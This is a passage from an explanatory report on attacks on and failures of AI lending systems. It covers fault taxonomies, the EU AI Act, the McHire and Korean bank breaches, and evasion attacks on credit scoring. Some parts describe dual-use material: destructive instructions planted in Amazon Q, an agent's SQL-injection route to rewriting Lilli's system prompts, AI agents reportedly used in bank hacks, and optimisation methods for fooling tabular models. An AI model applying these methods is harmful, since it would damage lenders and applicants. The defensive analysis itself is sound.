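# Attacks on and failures of deployed AI lending and decision systems, and the defences against them

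## What is an AI decision system, and where can it be attacked or fail?

An AI decision system is a trained model together with the data feeds, software and staff that turn its output into a decision about a person or a case. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and public agencies to award or stop benefits. In lending, the model typically estimates the probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower will not repay. The lender refuses an application when that probability is above a chosen cut-off.

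An AI decision system can decide wrongly or stop deciding. The cause may be a criminal who has broken into the lender's network, an applicant who lies, an employee who alters a record or a programmer who makes a mistake. It may also be a credit bureau (a company or public body that keeps people's borrowing records and supplies them to lenders) whose data are wrong or whose computers are down. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that European law regulates whole systems, while machine-learning research concentrates on models. For lending, it is more useful to look at the whole system, since many people who never touch the model can change its inputs or what happens to its output.

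### One loan application, from web form to decision

*Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services*, from the Institute for Future Initiatives at the University of Tokyo, works through a case called "Loan Examination AI", set in an unnamed Bank A. The case is a planning exercise and contains no actual attack or breakdown. It is useful because it sets out the parts of a lending system and the department responsible for each.

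Applicants begin at a web screen, where they must enter their name, age, gender, address, annual income, family structure, occupation and any other loans. They may add their assets, education, work details and lifestyle. They also state how much they want to borrow. The system fetches credit data from an outside bureau and, with the applicant's permission, social-media data and the bank's own records on that person. A regression model, which is a formula fitted to past loans, uses all this to calculate a score, an interest rate and a borrowing limit, which appear on the screen. Applicants who add information get a new prediction and can look back at the earlier ones, which is convenient for honest customers but also lets dishonest ones try out different answers.

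At this stage the figures are only an estimate. If the applicant goes on to apply, a member of the loan department prepares a detailed estimate with the AI's figures available, examines the application and makes the final decision, which may overturn the AI's. The department also receives a daily email about applicants whose limit was lower than the amount they wanted, with the inputs that most influenced each result. This alerts loan officers to customers the model may have treated too strictly, but a wrongly generous limit triggers no such email.

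The bank periodically retrains the model on anonymised loan records, bureau data and social-media data, and aims to keep bad debts within 2%. A false entry can therefore corrupt both the decision on that application and the data used to train the next version of the model. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of security in financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this feedback loop as the defining feature of such systems, in which small deviations spread through automated steps and persist when outputs return as inputs. They also observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels, such as the inputs any customer may supply.

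The first thing to establish about each part of the system is therefore who can change its contents in the ordinary course of work. At Bank A, the people who can do so differ a good deal from part to part.

| Part of the system | Who can write to it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | The applicant | Public cloud that the bank rents |
| Social-media data | The account holder and the platform | Outside the bank, with a copy in the rented cloud |
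| Credit bureau data | The bureau and the lenders that report to it | Outside the bank, with a copy in the rented cloud |
| Records of past loans | The loan department | Bank systems |
| Training data | The bank's technical departments, and indirectly everyone above | The bank's development environment |
| Model | The model development department | Built in the development environment, run in live service |
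| Standard for approval and final decision | The loan department | Bank procedures |

The Institute for Future Initiatives assigns protective tasks to the bank's management and departments, to applicants, and to the Financial Services Agency as supervisor. It assigns none to the credit bureau, the social-media platform or the cloud company, even though the bureau and the platform supply inputs to live decisions and the cloud company hosts them.

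Three of the case's twelve risk scenarios bear most directly on attack and failure. In "security protection", outsiders change the training data or the model, and the AI learns the wrong thing. In "false application", an applicant enters untrue personal information or links somebody else's social-media account. In "alternative operation for abnormalities", the AI's performance degrades, nobody at the bank switches to manual examination, and the work stalls.

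To find controls for such scenarios, the institute uses a method from *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020). A risk chain is an ordered path through the AI system, the organisation that runs it and the people who use it, with a control at each link. The chain for false applications has nine steps, including a warning about penalties, an automatic alert when answers contradict one another, a check with the applicant, and the removal of obvious falsehoods from the data. The chain for a missing switch to manual work has eleven steps, including an online application screen that runs without the model. This screen is part of a fallback, the prepared way of deciding, or of declining to decide, when a component or data source fails.

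The institute drew no chain for three of the twelve scenarios, which concern external attacks, leaked scores and breaches of privacy. The method is therefore least developed for protecting data and models. For an external attack, the summary lists only "security management" and an investigation of causes. None of the twelve scenarios covers an employee who deliberately changes a decision or a credit bureau feed that fails. The closest scenario to deliberate changes is one in which staff mislabel insolvent customers by mistake. In another scenario, staff trust the AI so much that their examination becomes a formality. This matters for every kind of attack and fault, because the loan officer's power to overrule the AI is the last check that can stop a bad input from leading to a bad loan.

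### A scorecard small enough to work by hand

Bank A's formula is not public, but a toy scorecard with made-up numbers is enough to show how a change in one input becomes a change in a decision. It has two inputs. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a person's income that goes on debt payments. The bureau score is a number that a credit bureau calculates from a person's borrowing record, and a higher score means a safer borrower. The scorecard combines them like this:

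z = −4.0 + 4 × (debt-to-income ratio) − 0.01 × (bureau score − 650)

The result, z, is the log-odds of default. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% chance of default means odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or one to nine. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. Modellers use them because a weighted sum of inputs can come out as any number, positive or negative, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. To get from log-odds back to a probability p, one reverses the two steps:

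p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, an applicant might have a ratio of 0.45 and a bureau score of 640. The ratio contributes 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, and the score, which is ten points below 650, contributes 0.1. Then z = −4.0 + 1.8 + 0.1 = −2.1, and the odds of default are e^(−2.1), or about 0.122. The probability of default is 0.122 / 1.122, or 10.9%, so a lender with a cut-off of 10% refuses the applicant.

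The applicant is only narrowly refused. With a bureau score of 650 and everything else the same, z falls to −2.2 and the probability of default to just under 10%, and the applicant gets the loan. A fall in the ratio from 0.45 to 0.425 has the same effect. For somebody with a ratio of 0.20 and a score of 700, the probability of default is 2.4%, and a ten-point error in the score would raise it to 2.7% without changing the decision. Small errors and small lies change decisions only near the cut-off. Accidental errors affect applicants at any distance from it, but someone who wants to cheat the system can look for cases close enough that a small change will alter the decision.

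### Security, faults and attacks

Security protects three things. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard set of definitions for computer engineers, describe them as follows:

- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, which in security means unauthorised ones. An intruder who edits Bank A's training data breaches it.
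- Availability is readiness for correct service. It is lost when the web form is down, or when the bureau data do not arrive.
- Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure. A leak of applicants' scores breaches it.

Unauthorised access is the use of a system, account or record by someone who has no right to it or who exceeds the right they have. It can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a decision can also be wrong while all three appear intact. For example, an applicant who understates her debts is allowed to fill in the form, and she does not alter stored records, take the system down or learn any secrets. The lender may still approve a loan that it would otherwise have refused. To classify her case, a programmer's mistake or a credit bureau's clerical error, we need terms for causes as well as for the things at risk.

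Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state in the system, and a failure occurs when the service people receive departs from the correct one. Suppose that Bank A's software misreads any debt figure containing a comma. This fault lies dormant until an applicant types a comma and the system stores a debt that is too small, which is an error. If the applicant is near the cut-off, the error turns a refusal into an approval, and the lending decision has failed. If the applicant is far from the cut-off, the error may remain in the records for years without changing a decision. A vulnerability is an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm. For example, a form that accepts any stated income without evidence allows a false income to affect the lending decision.

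Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints and arrive at 31 likely combinations. Two of the viewpoints are enough to organise the faults in lending systems: whether someone intended harm, and whether the fault arose inside or outside the system.

| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the lender** | An intruder changes the training data; an applicant hides a debt | The bureau files a stranger's default under the applicant's name; the bureau's service goes down |
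| **Inside the lender** | A loan officer raises a friend's recorded income | An engineer puts the wrong version of the model into service |

Whether a fault is malicious or accidental depends on the objective of the person who causes it. In the 2004 paper, a person who causes a malicious fault aims to halt or disrupt service, to reach confidential information, or to modify the system improperly. These goals threaten availability, confidentiality and integrity respectively. Non-malicious faults include mistakes, but also bad decisions that people make knowingly and without ill will, such as an engineer's decision to switch off a slow data check to meet a deadline. "Accidental" is therefore a loose label for everything without a malicious purpose, and the paper objects to the word where the real cause is incompetence.

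Whether an attacker is an insider depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues count administrators and users as part of a computer system's environment, so an administrator who exceeds their rights commits an external intrusion. An AI decision system, as defined at the outset, includes the lender's staff, which makes the same administrator an insider. Insider tampering is the deliberate alteration of inputs, data, code, model or settings by someone with legitimate access. The boundary matters in practice because a lender can screen, supervise and dismiss its own employees but not the staff of a credit bureau.

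An IT or database failure is an attack only when someone causes it with a malicious aim, and most such failures are accidents. They belong in the same analysis as attacks because both can lead to the same wrong decision. In the scorecard example, suppose that an applicant with a ratio of 0.45 has a true bureau score of 650 and deserves a loan, but the model receives 640. The bureau could have mixed up two people's records, a hacker could have altered the score on its way to the bank, a bank programmer could have introduced a bug, or a clerk with a grudge could have typed in the lower number. In all four cases the model calculates 10.9% and the lender refuses the loan. Comparing the score with the bureau's own copy would miss the bureau's mistake, because that copy is wrong too, but it would expose the other three errors, malicious or not.

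Motive still matters because an attacker, unlike a software bug, chooses when to act, hides the evidence and tries again after a repair. A defence that works well against random errors may therefore do poorly against a person who knows how it works.

None of the four refusals would raise an alarm either. In this report, a silent failure is one in which the system keeps producing decisions, but wrong ones, without an error message. Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently, for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call wrong output without a warning "unsignaled". Staff and customers soon notice when a lender's system stops, but if it continues with bad data, the first sign may be a rise in unpaid loans months later. People whom the lender wrongly refused leave no repayment record that could reveal the mistake.

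### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its Article 15 covers both attacks and faults by setting standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. A faulty credit bureau feed fits this description well. Developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to meet the requirement, but the paragraph does not make them compulsory. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

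Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components. The paragraph also covers model flaws, attacks on confidentiality, and evasion attacks, in which someone chooses or alters the inputs of one case so that a finished model misjudges it.

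Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones, and they criticise the split. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both as matters of cybersecurity, so the word means different things in the two laws, even though a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The split is also a practical problem for lenders, because a bank that finds a score of 640 that should be 650 does not yet know whether the cause was intentional, and so which paragraph applies.

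The wording fits insiders poorly, because an employee with a valid password is hardly an unauthorised third party. The passage on data poisoning does not specify who the attacker must be, so it may cover an employee who corrupts training data. It is less clear whether a loan officer who edits a single application is covered.

The Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud, according to a summary by Leaseurope, the trade association of Europe's leasing companies. A credit scoring system remains high-risk even when a human makes the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes as examples a score that merely supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, and a score that a credit agency calculates for other firms to use. Bank A's system would very probably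 be high-risk if it operated in Europe, even with a loan officer involved. Because of the fraud exception, Article 15 does not apply to a bank's fraud filter. However, the Commission classes a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits as high-risk, because the flag can delay or block a payment that someone depends on.

None of this binds lenders yet. The requirements for credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and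 meets certain conditions in that act.

The high-risk rules apply to a credit-scoring system already in service before 2 December 2027 only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Banks retrain their models far more often than they redesign them, so the number of older systems covered will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

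## How do outsiders break into lenders' systems, and what can they change?

Outsiders who attack a lender usually start by looking for a login page, a server or a supplier that will get them into the network, rather than with its model. What they can do next depends on the rights they gain there. Read access lets them copy applicants' data and learn how the lender scores people, while write access lets them alter records, settings or the model. An attacker with neither may still be able to stop the system from working.

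### Common ways in

The simplest way to break in is to log in with someone else's password. Many people reuse passwords, so criminals who steal a list of usernames and passwords from one website use software to try every pair on other sites. This is called credential stuffing. If one pair in a thousand works, criminals with a list of a million pairs can get into a thousand accounts, and each login looks to the lender like the real owner's.

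Attackers also look for unpatched software. Makers issue patches to repair security flaws, but a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, so firms that are slow to install it become easier to attack. Once a maker stops supporting a product, new flaws in it usually go unrepaired.

Banks give loan agents, the outside salespeople who find borrowers for them, a website called a partner portal for checking the progress of applications. The site has to authenticate its users, which means establishing who they are, and authorise each request, which means checking that this user may see this record. Programmers sometimes build the login but forget the check on each record. On such a site, an agent, or anyone who has stolen an agent's password, can open application 1001, change the number in the web address to 1002 and read a stranger's application.

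McHire, the recruitment website that the software company Paradox.ai runs for McDonald's restaurants, had a weak password and did not check whether users were allowed to see an applicant's record. Its chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they can work, and directs them to a personality test. On 30 June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login page for Paradox.ai's own staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant, as Carroll explains in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025). They then found a request that fetched an applicant's record by its number. Their own test application had a number above 64 million, and they could read other applicants' chats and contact details by lowering it.

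Paradox.ai closed the holes within about a day. It said nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that it should have shut the account down. It also said the researchers had viewed seven records, five of them with personal information, and that no one else had used the account. The widely reported figure of 64 million is therefore an estimate of how many records were accessible, not how many were stolen.

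The case also shows how a supplier can expose its customers. McDonald's did not write the faulty software, and its restaurants could not have repaired it. A lender that rents its application form or scoring software is in the same position, and an intruder who breaks into the software company's systems may reach the records of applicants to many lenders at once.

### What intruders can do with read and write access

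An intruder with read-only access cannot directly change a lending decision, but can steal applications. These contain most of what a criminal needs to apply for a loan in someone else's name, or to phone the applicant and pose as the bank. The intruder may also find the scoring formula and cut-off, and could then calculate which false answer would secure a loan without first testing answers on the application form.

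The damage an intruder with write access can do depends on what they alter. Raising one applicant's bureau score changes one decision at most. Changing the constant in the previous section's scorecard from −4.0 to −4.2 lowers every applicant's calculated log-odds of default by 0.2. The official cut-off is still 10%, but the lender now approves people whose probability of default, by the original formula, is as high as 12%. This would be a silent failure, since no single application looks wrong. An intruder who replaces the whole model file can be more selective and leave most decisions unchanged.

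Thieves who can alter records in a system that holds money can often transfer the money without waiting for a loan. This is probably one reason public accounts of break-ins seldom mention altered scores. Another may be that lenders fail to notice the alterations.

Outsiders have changed the instructions of a deployed AI system at least once. In July 2025 someone added instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers install in their code editor. Amazon then released the altered version to customers. The intruder had used an access token, a digital key for automated tasks, that Amazon had given too many permissions. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error.

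In a security test in early 2026, the start-up CodeWall directed its own AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall reported in March that within two hours the agent could read and write to Lilli's live database. It had found an SQL injection flaw, a decades-old type of mistake in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how the assistant answers, and an attacker could have rewritten them with one command, without a new software release for anyone to review. McKinsey repaired the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had reached client data.

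Neither system grants loans, and there seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of outsiders rewriting a lender's scoring model. But many lenders keep cut-offs and other settings in ordinary databases, where an SQL injection could do the same harm.

### Ransomware and flooding

Ransomware encrypts a firm's files, and the attackers demand money for the key. In a flooding attack, many computers send a website so many requests that real customers cannot get through. Flooding does not require a break-in, and the disruption normally ends when the traffic does. Ransomware usually takes longer to recover from, because staff have to rebuild their systems and make sure the intruders have gone.

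Ransomware from a group called GUNRA disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance for 64 hours in July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). The company's products include guarantees for housing loans, so a bank that relies on one may have to delay a loan even though its own computers are working. Attackers also seem to run little risk of being identified. South Korean financial firms had reported 18 suspected hacking attacks from overseas since 2024, and investigators had identified the attackers in two, according to figures in the same article that a member of parliament obtained from the financial supervisor.

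### The South Korean breaches of autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms, summoned the sector's security chiefs to discuss hackers who use advanced AI (Financial News, *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats*, 2026). Three weeks later, on 30 September, Shinhan Bank discovered that data on about 25,000 customers had leaked. By the evening of 2 October, four more lenders had reported leaks. The table draws on *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) and a more detailed Korean account, *해킹 공격에 줄줄이 뚫려* (Lee Do-hoon, 2026).

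| Lender | System that intruders entered | People affected | Main data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | Application lookup service for loan agents | About 25,000 customers | Names, phone numbers, annual income, calculated loan limits |
| KB Kookmin Bank | Mobile work system for employees | 119 customers | Names, phone numbers, addresses, encrypted identity numbers |
| Hana Bank | Sales support system | 89 customers | Names, identity numbers, addresses, workplaces |
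| BNK Busan Bank | Mobile sales system for employees, among others | 11 outsourced developers | Names, phone numbers, email addresses, birth dates |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | Not specified | About 40,000 customers | Names, phone numbers, birth dates |

Intruders entered the four commercial banks through systems for employees and loan agents, not the websites and apps that customers use. Kookmin and Hana said these systems were separate from their internet and mobile banking. Shinhan said the intruder had bypassed authentication, and Busan described an attack on a software vulnerability. Attackers also targeted two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, but there is no known leak from either.

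Korean media also reported traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language AI tool for testing a network's defences, on a server that the Shinhan attackers had probably used. Investigators suspected that the server had been used for credential stuffing, which relies on valid passwords. This is hard to reconcile with Shinhan's account that the attackers bypassed the login, since they would not have needed passwords to do that. The attackers may have tried both methods.

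On 4 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which sets policy for the sector, told firms to close unnecessary outside connections and check for logins that were missing or could be bypassed. By 14 October it knew of 16 affected firms and about 100,000 leaked records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included Hyundai Capital, which provides consumer credit, and two online lenders, PFCT and Mouda. The regulators had also examined 555 financial firms in 12 areas of security, and 130 (23.4%) fell short. Common weaknesses were missing patches, poor control of products their makers no longer supported, no round-the-clock monitoring, and gaps in authentication and authorisation for systems open to the outside.

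The total kept rising, and by 3 November 37 firms had reported 40 incidents and about 473,000 leaked records, according to figures the FSC published two days later. The firms included four banks, five savings banks, two credit finance companies and four online investment-linked lenders, which match borrowers with investors. Part of the increase may come from earlier intrusions that investigators found by using the attackers' known internet addresses. But FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon said that breaches had continued after the order of 4 October, many of them through neglected peripheral systems. He said some companies had failed to prepare even after a breach elsewhere in their own group (Do Su-hwa (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"*).

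Press accounts disagree about what leaked. On 14 October, the FSC said that the data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers), but that it had found no leaked account or card numbers. *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), The Korea Herald's English report of the 5 November briefing, states that the leaked data did not include customers' names, identity numbers or account numbers.

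Two Korean reports of the same briefing contradict this. Do Su-hwa (2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건*, and Cho (2026), in *'금융권 47.3만건 유출'*, both list names, identity numbers and account numbers among the leaked data. According to both, the FSC had not found theft of information, such as account passwords, that could allow fraudulent payments. The English report seems to have mistakenly listed the leaked items as the ones the FSC had not found to be stolen. Hana Bank had also acknowledged in early October that customers' identity numbers were exposed. Names and identity numbers therefore did leak. Between the two briefings, the FSC changed its position on account numbers, which it had not found among the stolen data in October but included in November.

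The attackers read data and also stole about 1 billion won ($745,000), mainly from small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic payment companies and online lenders. The money came from accounts where the companies pooled customers' funds, including deposits at online lenders. The authorities knew of no individual customer who had lost money.

No official account mentions an altered lending decision, score or model, but this is weaker evidence than a finding that none was altered. The regulators' totals cover leaked records and stolen money, so they would not include a changed score. The FSS expected its inspection of Shinhan alone to take months, according to The Korea Herald's *Some 25,000 customers' info leaked from Shinhan Bank* (2026).

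The Shinhan data could still affect future decisions. They link thousands of people's incomes to the borrowing limits the bank calculated for them, which would help a thief work out part of the formula for those limits. The estimate would be rough, because a limit also depends on other factors, such as existing debts, and there is no report that anyone has tried. The FSS was more worried about telephone fraud. It warned customers that a caller who knows their income and borrowing limit may be a criminal posing as a loan adviser (Jun, 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*).

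### Which defences would have stopped these intrusions?

Multi-factor login requires something besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. It would have kept Carroll and Curry out of the McHire test account, and it stops most credential stuffing. It would not have helped at Shinhan if the intruder did bypass the login, because that would have skipped the code as well as the password.

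The better defence against a bypass is to check authorisation for every record on the lender's server, separately from the login page. At McHire, this would have limited the researchers to the applicants of one test restaurant. A loan agents' portal with the same check would show each agent only their own customers and refuse requests that did not come from a known agent. Shinhan's intruder would then have needed many agents' accounts to collect 25,000 records. The check does not stop an intruder who steals the account of an employee whose job requires access to all records.

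Patching might have prevented the attack on Busan Bank's mobile sales system, but only if the vulnerability was in a product that had a patch. If the flaw is in software that the bank wrote or commissioned, no outside vendor will supply a patch, and the bank has to find the flaw by testing. The bank must also know that the system exists. The FSC gave firms until 30 November to check the outside connections of systems in their registers, and until 31 December for systems missing from them. It will also require large firms to have outside specialists test for vulnerabilities twice a year, up from once.

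Network separation keeps internal systems on a network with no direct connection to the internet. South Korea has long required financial firms to use it, and it may have helped to keep the intruders at Kookmin and Hana away from customers' transaction data. It could not protect the portals, because agents and employees have to reach them from outside.

The FSC intends to abolish the rule. Financial News' *Lee Eok-won* (2026) quotes the FSC's chairman as saying in July that this would let capable firms "defend AI attacks with AI". The breaches did not change his mind, and in November he announced a task force to plan the full repeal. One replacement under discussion is zero trust, in which every request is checked for authorisation, even if it comes from inside the network. If the rule were repealed without such a replacement, an intruder who got into an agents' portal would have an easier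 route to the scoring model. Many of the 130 deficient firms have weak access checks, which suggests that they will find it hard to implement zero trust well.

Developers usually protect the model itself with a digital signature. The developer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the model file, and the live system checks that code with a matching public key before it loads the file. If an intruder changes even one weight, the check fails. Signatures would have made no difference in the Korean breaches, since the intruders are not known to have touched a model. They would not have protected Amazon either, because the malicious text went through Amazon's own release process, which would have signed it along with everything else. Lilli's instructions were stored in a database, and a lender with a similar design would have to sign its prompts and cut-offs as well as its model files, and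 keep the signing key where an intruder in the database cannot reach it.

Round-the-clock monitoring can limit how much intruders take, though it does not keep them out. A loan agent might look up a few dozen applications in a day, so a portal that stops an account after a hundred would lose far fewer than 25,000 records. The attackers struck during a long public holiday in October, when fewer security staff were at work, and some brokerages kept their security staff working through the weekend. After the news from Shinhan and Kookmin, Woori Bank blocked the attackers' known internet addresses and searched its logs for earlier visits. These steps take little effort and are worth doing, but attackers can rent new addresses within minutes.

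It is difficult to say how much the Korean checks achieved. Although 425 firms passed, 21 firms had reported breaches by early November. It is unclear how many of the 21 had passed and how many of their breaches came after the check. The first round relied on a checklist that firms completed themselves. In the new round, firms must record what they examined and why they judged it safe, and the FSS can send inspectors if the answers seem inadequate. Firms must also shut down any service with a serious vulnerability. They may reopen it before a full repair only if the service is important, other protections are in place and the chief executive approves.

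### What do AI-run attacks change?

On 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had been used in at least some of the Korean attacks, and that people without specialised skills could now hack easily (Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Eight days later, the FSC was still investigating whether the attackers had used AI and whether one group was behind all the incidents, according to Do Su-hwa (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출*.

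The most specific evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker combined ARTEX with three AI models from different companies: DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking person or group seeking money. That identification is still tentative, because anyone can download ARTEX for free and the 30 or so internet addresses in the case were spread across at least a dozen countries and territories. If CrowdStrike is right about the models, no single AI company could have stopped the attacker just by refusing to help with hacking.

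The AI does not seem to have needed new methods. *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) describes the apparent failures as "ordinary cyber hygiene", and the FSC's list of deficiencies supports this. CodeWall's agent also used a type of flaw in the Lilli test that programmers have known about since the 1990s.

AI's biggest effect is to reduce the effort needed to find weak systems. A human intruder has limited time and tends to spend it on large banks and their main websites, so a forgotten portal at a small savings bank may stay vulnerable for years without being attacked. An AI agent can try thousands of such systems, read the error messages and adjust its next attempt. The Korean evidence fits this pattern. Regulators and industry officials suspected that the attackers were scanning many companies for weaknesses instead of pursuing one target, and many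 of the later reports came from small and medium-sized firms. The pace was also unusual, with 40 incidents in five weeks compared with 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, although the two counts use different definitions. Older automated scanners can also search widely, so the pattern does not prove that an AI agent directed the attacks.

This makes small and obscure systems a higher priority for lenders than they used to be. A bank that secures its main website and model but leaves an old agents' portal open can no longer count on attackers overlooking the portal. It also has less time to install a patch once the software's maker has published it. Defenders can use the same tools, as CodeWall did at McKinsey, and the FSC plans to offer smaller firms an AI service that searches continuously for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs. Someone still has to make those repairs without breaking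 the service that agents and borrowers depend on.

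## Can an applicant get a wrong decision without breaking in?

An applicant can sometimes get a wrong decision just by what they enter on the form. The applicant in the scorecard example had a debt-to-income ratio of 0.45, a bureau score of 640 and a probability of default of 10.9%, so the lender refused her at a cut-off of 10%. If she overstates her income by 12.5%, the ratio falls to 0.45 / 1.125 = 0.40. Then z = −4.0 + 1.6 + 0.1 = −2.3, the probability of default is 9.1%, and she gets the loan, though an overstatement of 6% would have been enough.

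No security log would show anything unusual, since the lender's only mistake was to rely on a number it had not checked.

### Lies, real changes and computed attacks

A false statement changes what the lender sees but not the applicant's finances. Applicants can also change their finances just to raise their score. For example, someone might use her savings to pay off a credit card just before she applies, then run the balance up again once she has the loan. Everything on her form is true, but she is no more likely to repay than before.

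An evasion attack can use either method. In security research, the term usually means an attack in which a program searches for the change that gets the wrong decision with the least effort. The overstated income is a cruder version that relies on guesswork.

Applicants who know a lender's decision rule can change their attributes to satisfy it, a problem researchers call strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, here the lender, and a Contestant, here the applicant. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The Contestant can change her attributes from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and she picks the x′ with the highest value of f(x′) − c(x, x′). An applicant who would otherwise be refused therefore changes her attributes if she can get approved at a cost below 1. The Jury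 wants f(x′) to match the right decision for her original attributes as often as possible.

Suppose it is worthwhile for every applicant in the toy scorecard to lower her ratio by 0.05. This takes 0.2 off her predicted log-odds of default, so people with a true probability of default of nearly 12% can get loans. The lender can compensate by lowering its cut-off to 8.3%, which restores the old dividing line for everyone who games the scorecard. But it then refuses an honest applicant with a true probability of 9%, whom it would have accepted under the old cut-off.

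How well a lender can do in this game depends on what it costs applicants to change their attributes. Hardt and colleagues found fast, near-optimal methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a value for the new attributes minus a value for the old ones. They also proved that, for costs in general, even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard to find, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a hardness proof for a more modest goal, finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

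A model can lose much of its accuracy if it ignores how people respond to it. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a model was right 81% of the time when people stayed as they were, but only about 54% of the time when they responded to it. Coin-tossing would score 50%. A model trained to expect the responses came close to the original accuracy. However, the lender needs a fair idea of how much effort or money each change takes, which the experiment supplied.

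The game also treats every change as gaming, because the right decision depends on the applicant's original attributes. A borrower who pays off her card and keeps it paid off has become a safer customer, but approving her would still count as an error if she was a bad risk before. Lenders want to encourage that kind of change, so they need to know which inputs reflect lasting habits and which an applicant can improve temporarily.

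### How a program finds a useful change

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define an evasion attack as an optimisation problem. Given an application x, the attacker looks for a set of changes δ that meets three conditions:

- The model gives the wrong answer for x + δ.
- The size of δ is no more than a limit, ε.
- The altered application x + δ satisfies Ω, a set of rules that every genuine application obeys.

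Researchers developed most of these attacks on images, where the last condition hardly matters. A program can change any pixel independently, and if each change is small a person sees the same picture. In a loan application, some fields are outside the applicant's control and others have to agree with each other. Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules into four types, which look like this in lending:

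- Immutability: the applicant cannot edit her record of past defaults.
- Boundaries: income cannot be negative.
- Type: the number of accounts is a whole number.
- Relationships: the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts, and the monthly payment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term.

A small change can also be conspicuous. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a stated income that no longer fits the applicant's employment status or declared expenses, which could alert a loan officer or an automatic check. Some fields also take more effort to change than others, since typing a higher income is easier than producing a matching payslip. *CaFA* (2025) therefore accounts for this effort, along with the rules, when searching for changes to make.

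If the program has access to the model, it can calculate the model's gradient, which shows how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy scorecard, cutting the ratio by 0.01 lowers the log-odds by 0.04, the same effect as adding four points to the bureau score. The program adjusts the fields it is allowed to change in the direction that helps most, checks the result and repeats.

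To keep the application valid, Simonetto and colleagues subtract a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity the program is trying to increase. An application that lists seven open accounts but only six accounts in total gets a penalty of 1, and a valid one gets none. A repair step recalculates any field that can be calculated from the others. If this fails, a slower genetic search generates many variants of the application, keeps the best and varies those again.

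### An experiment on 396,000 loans

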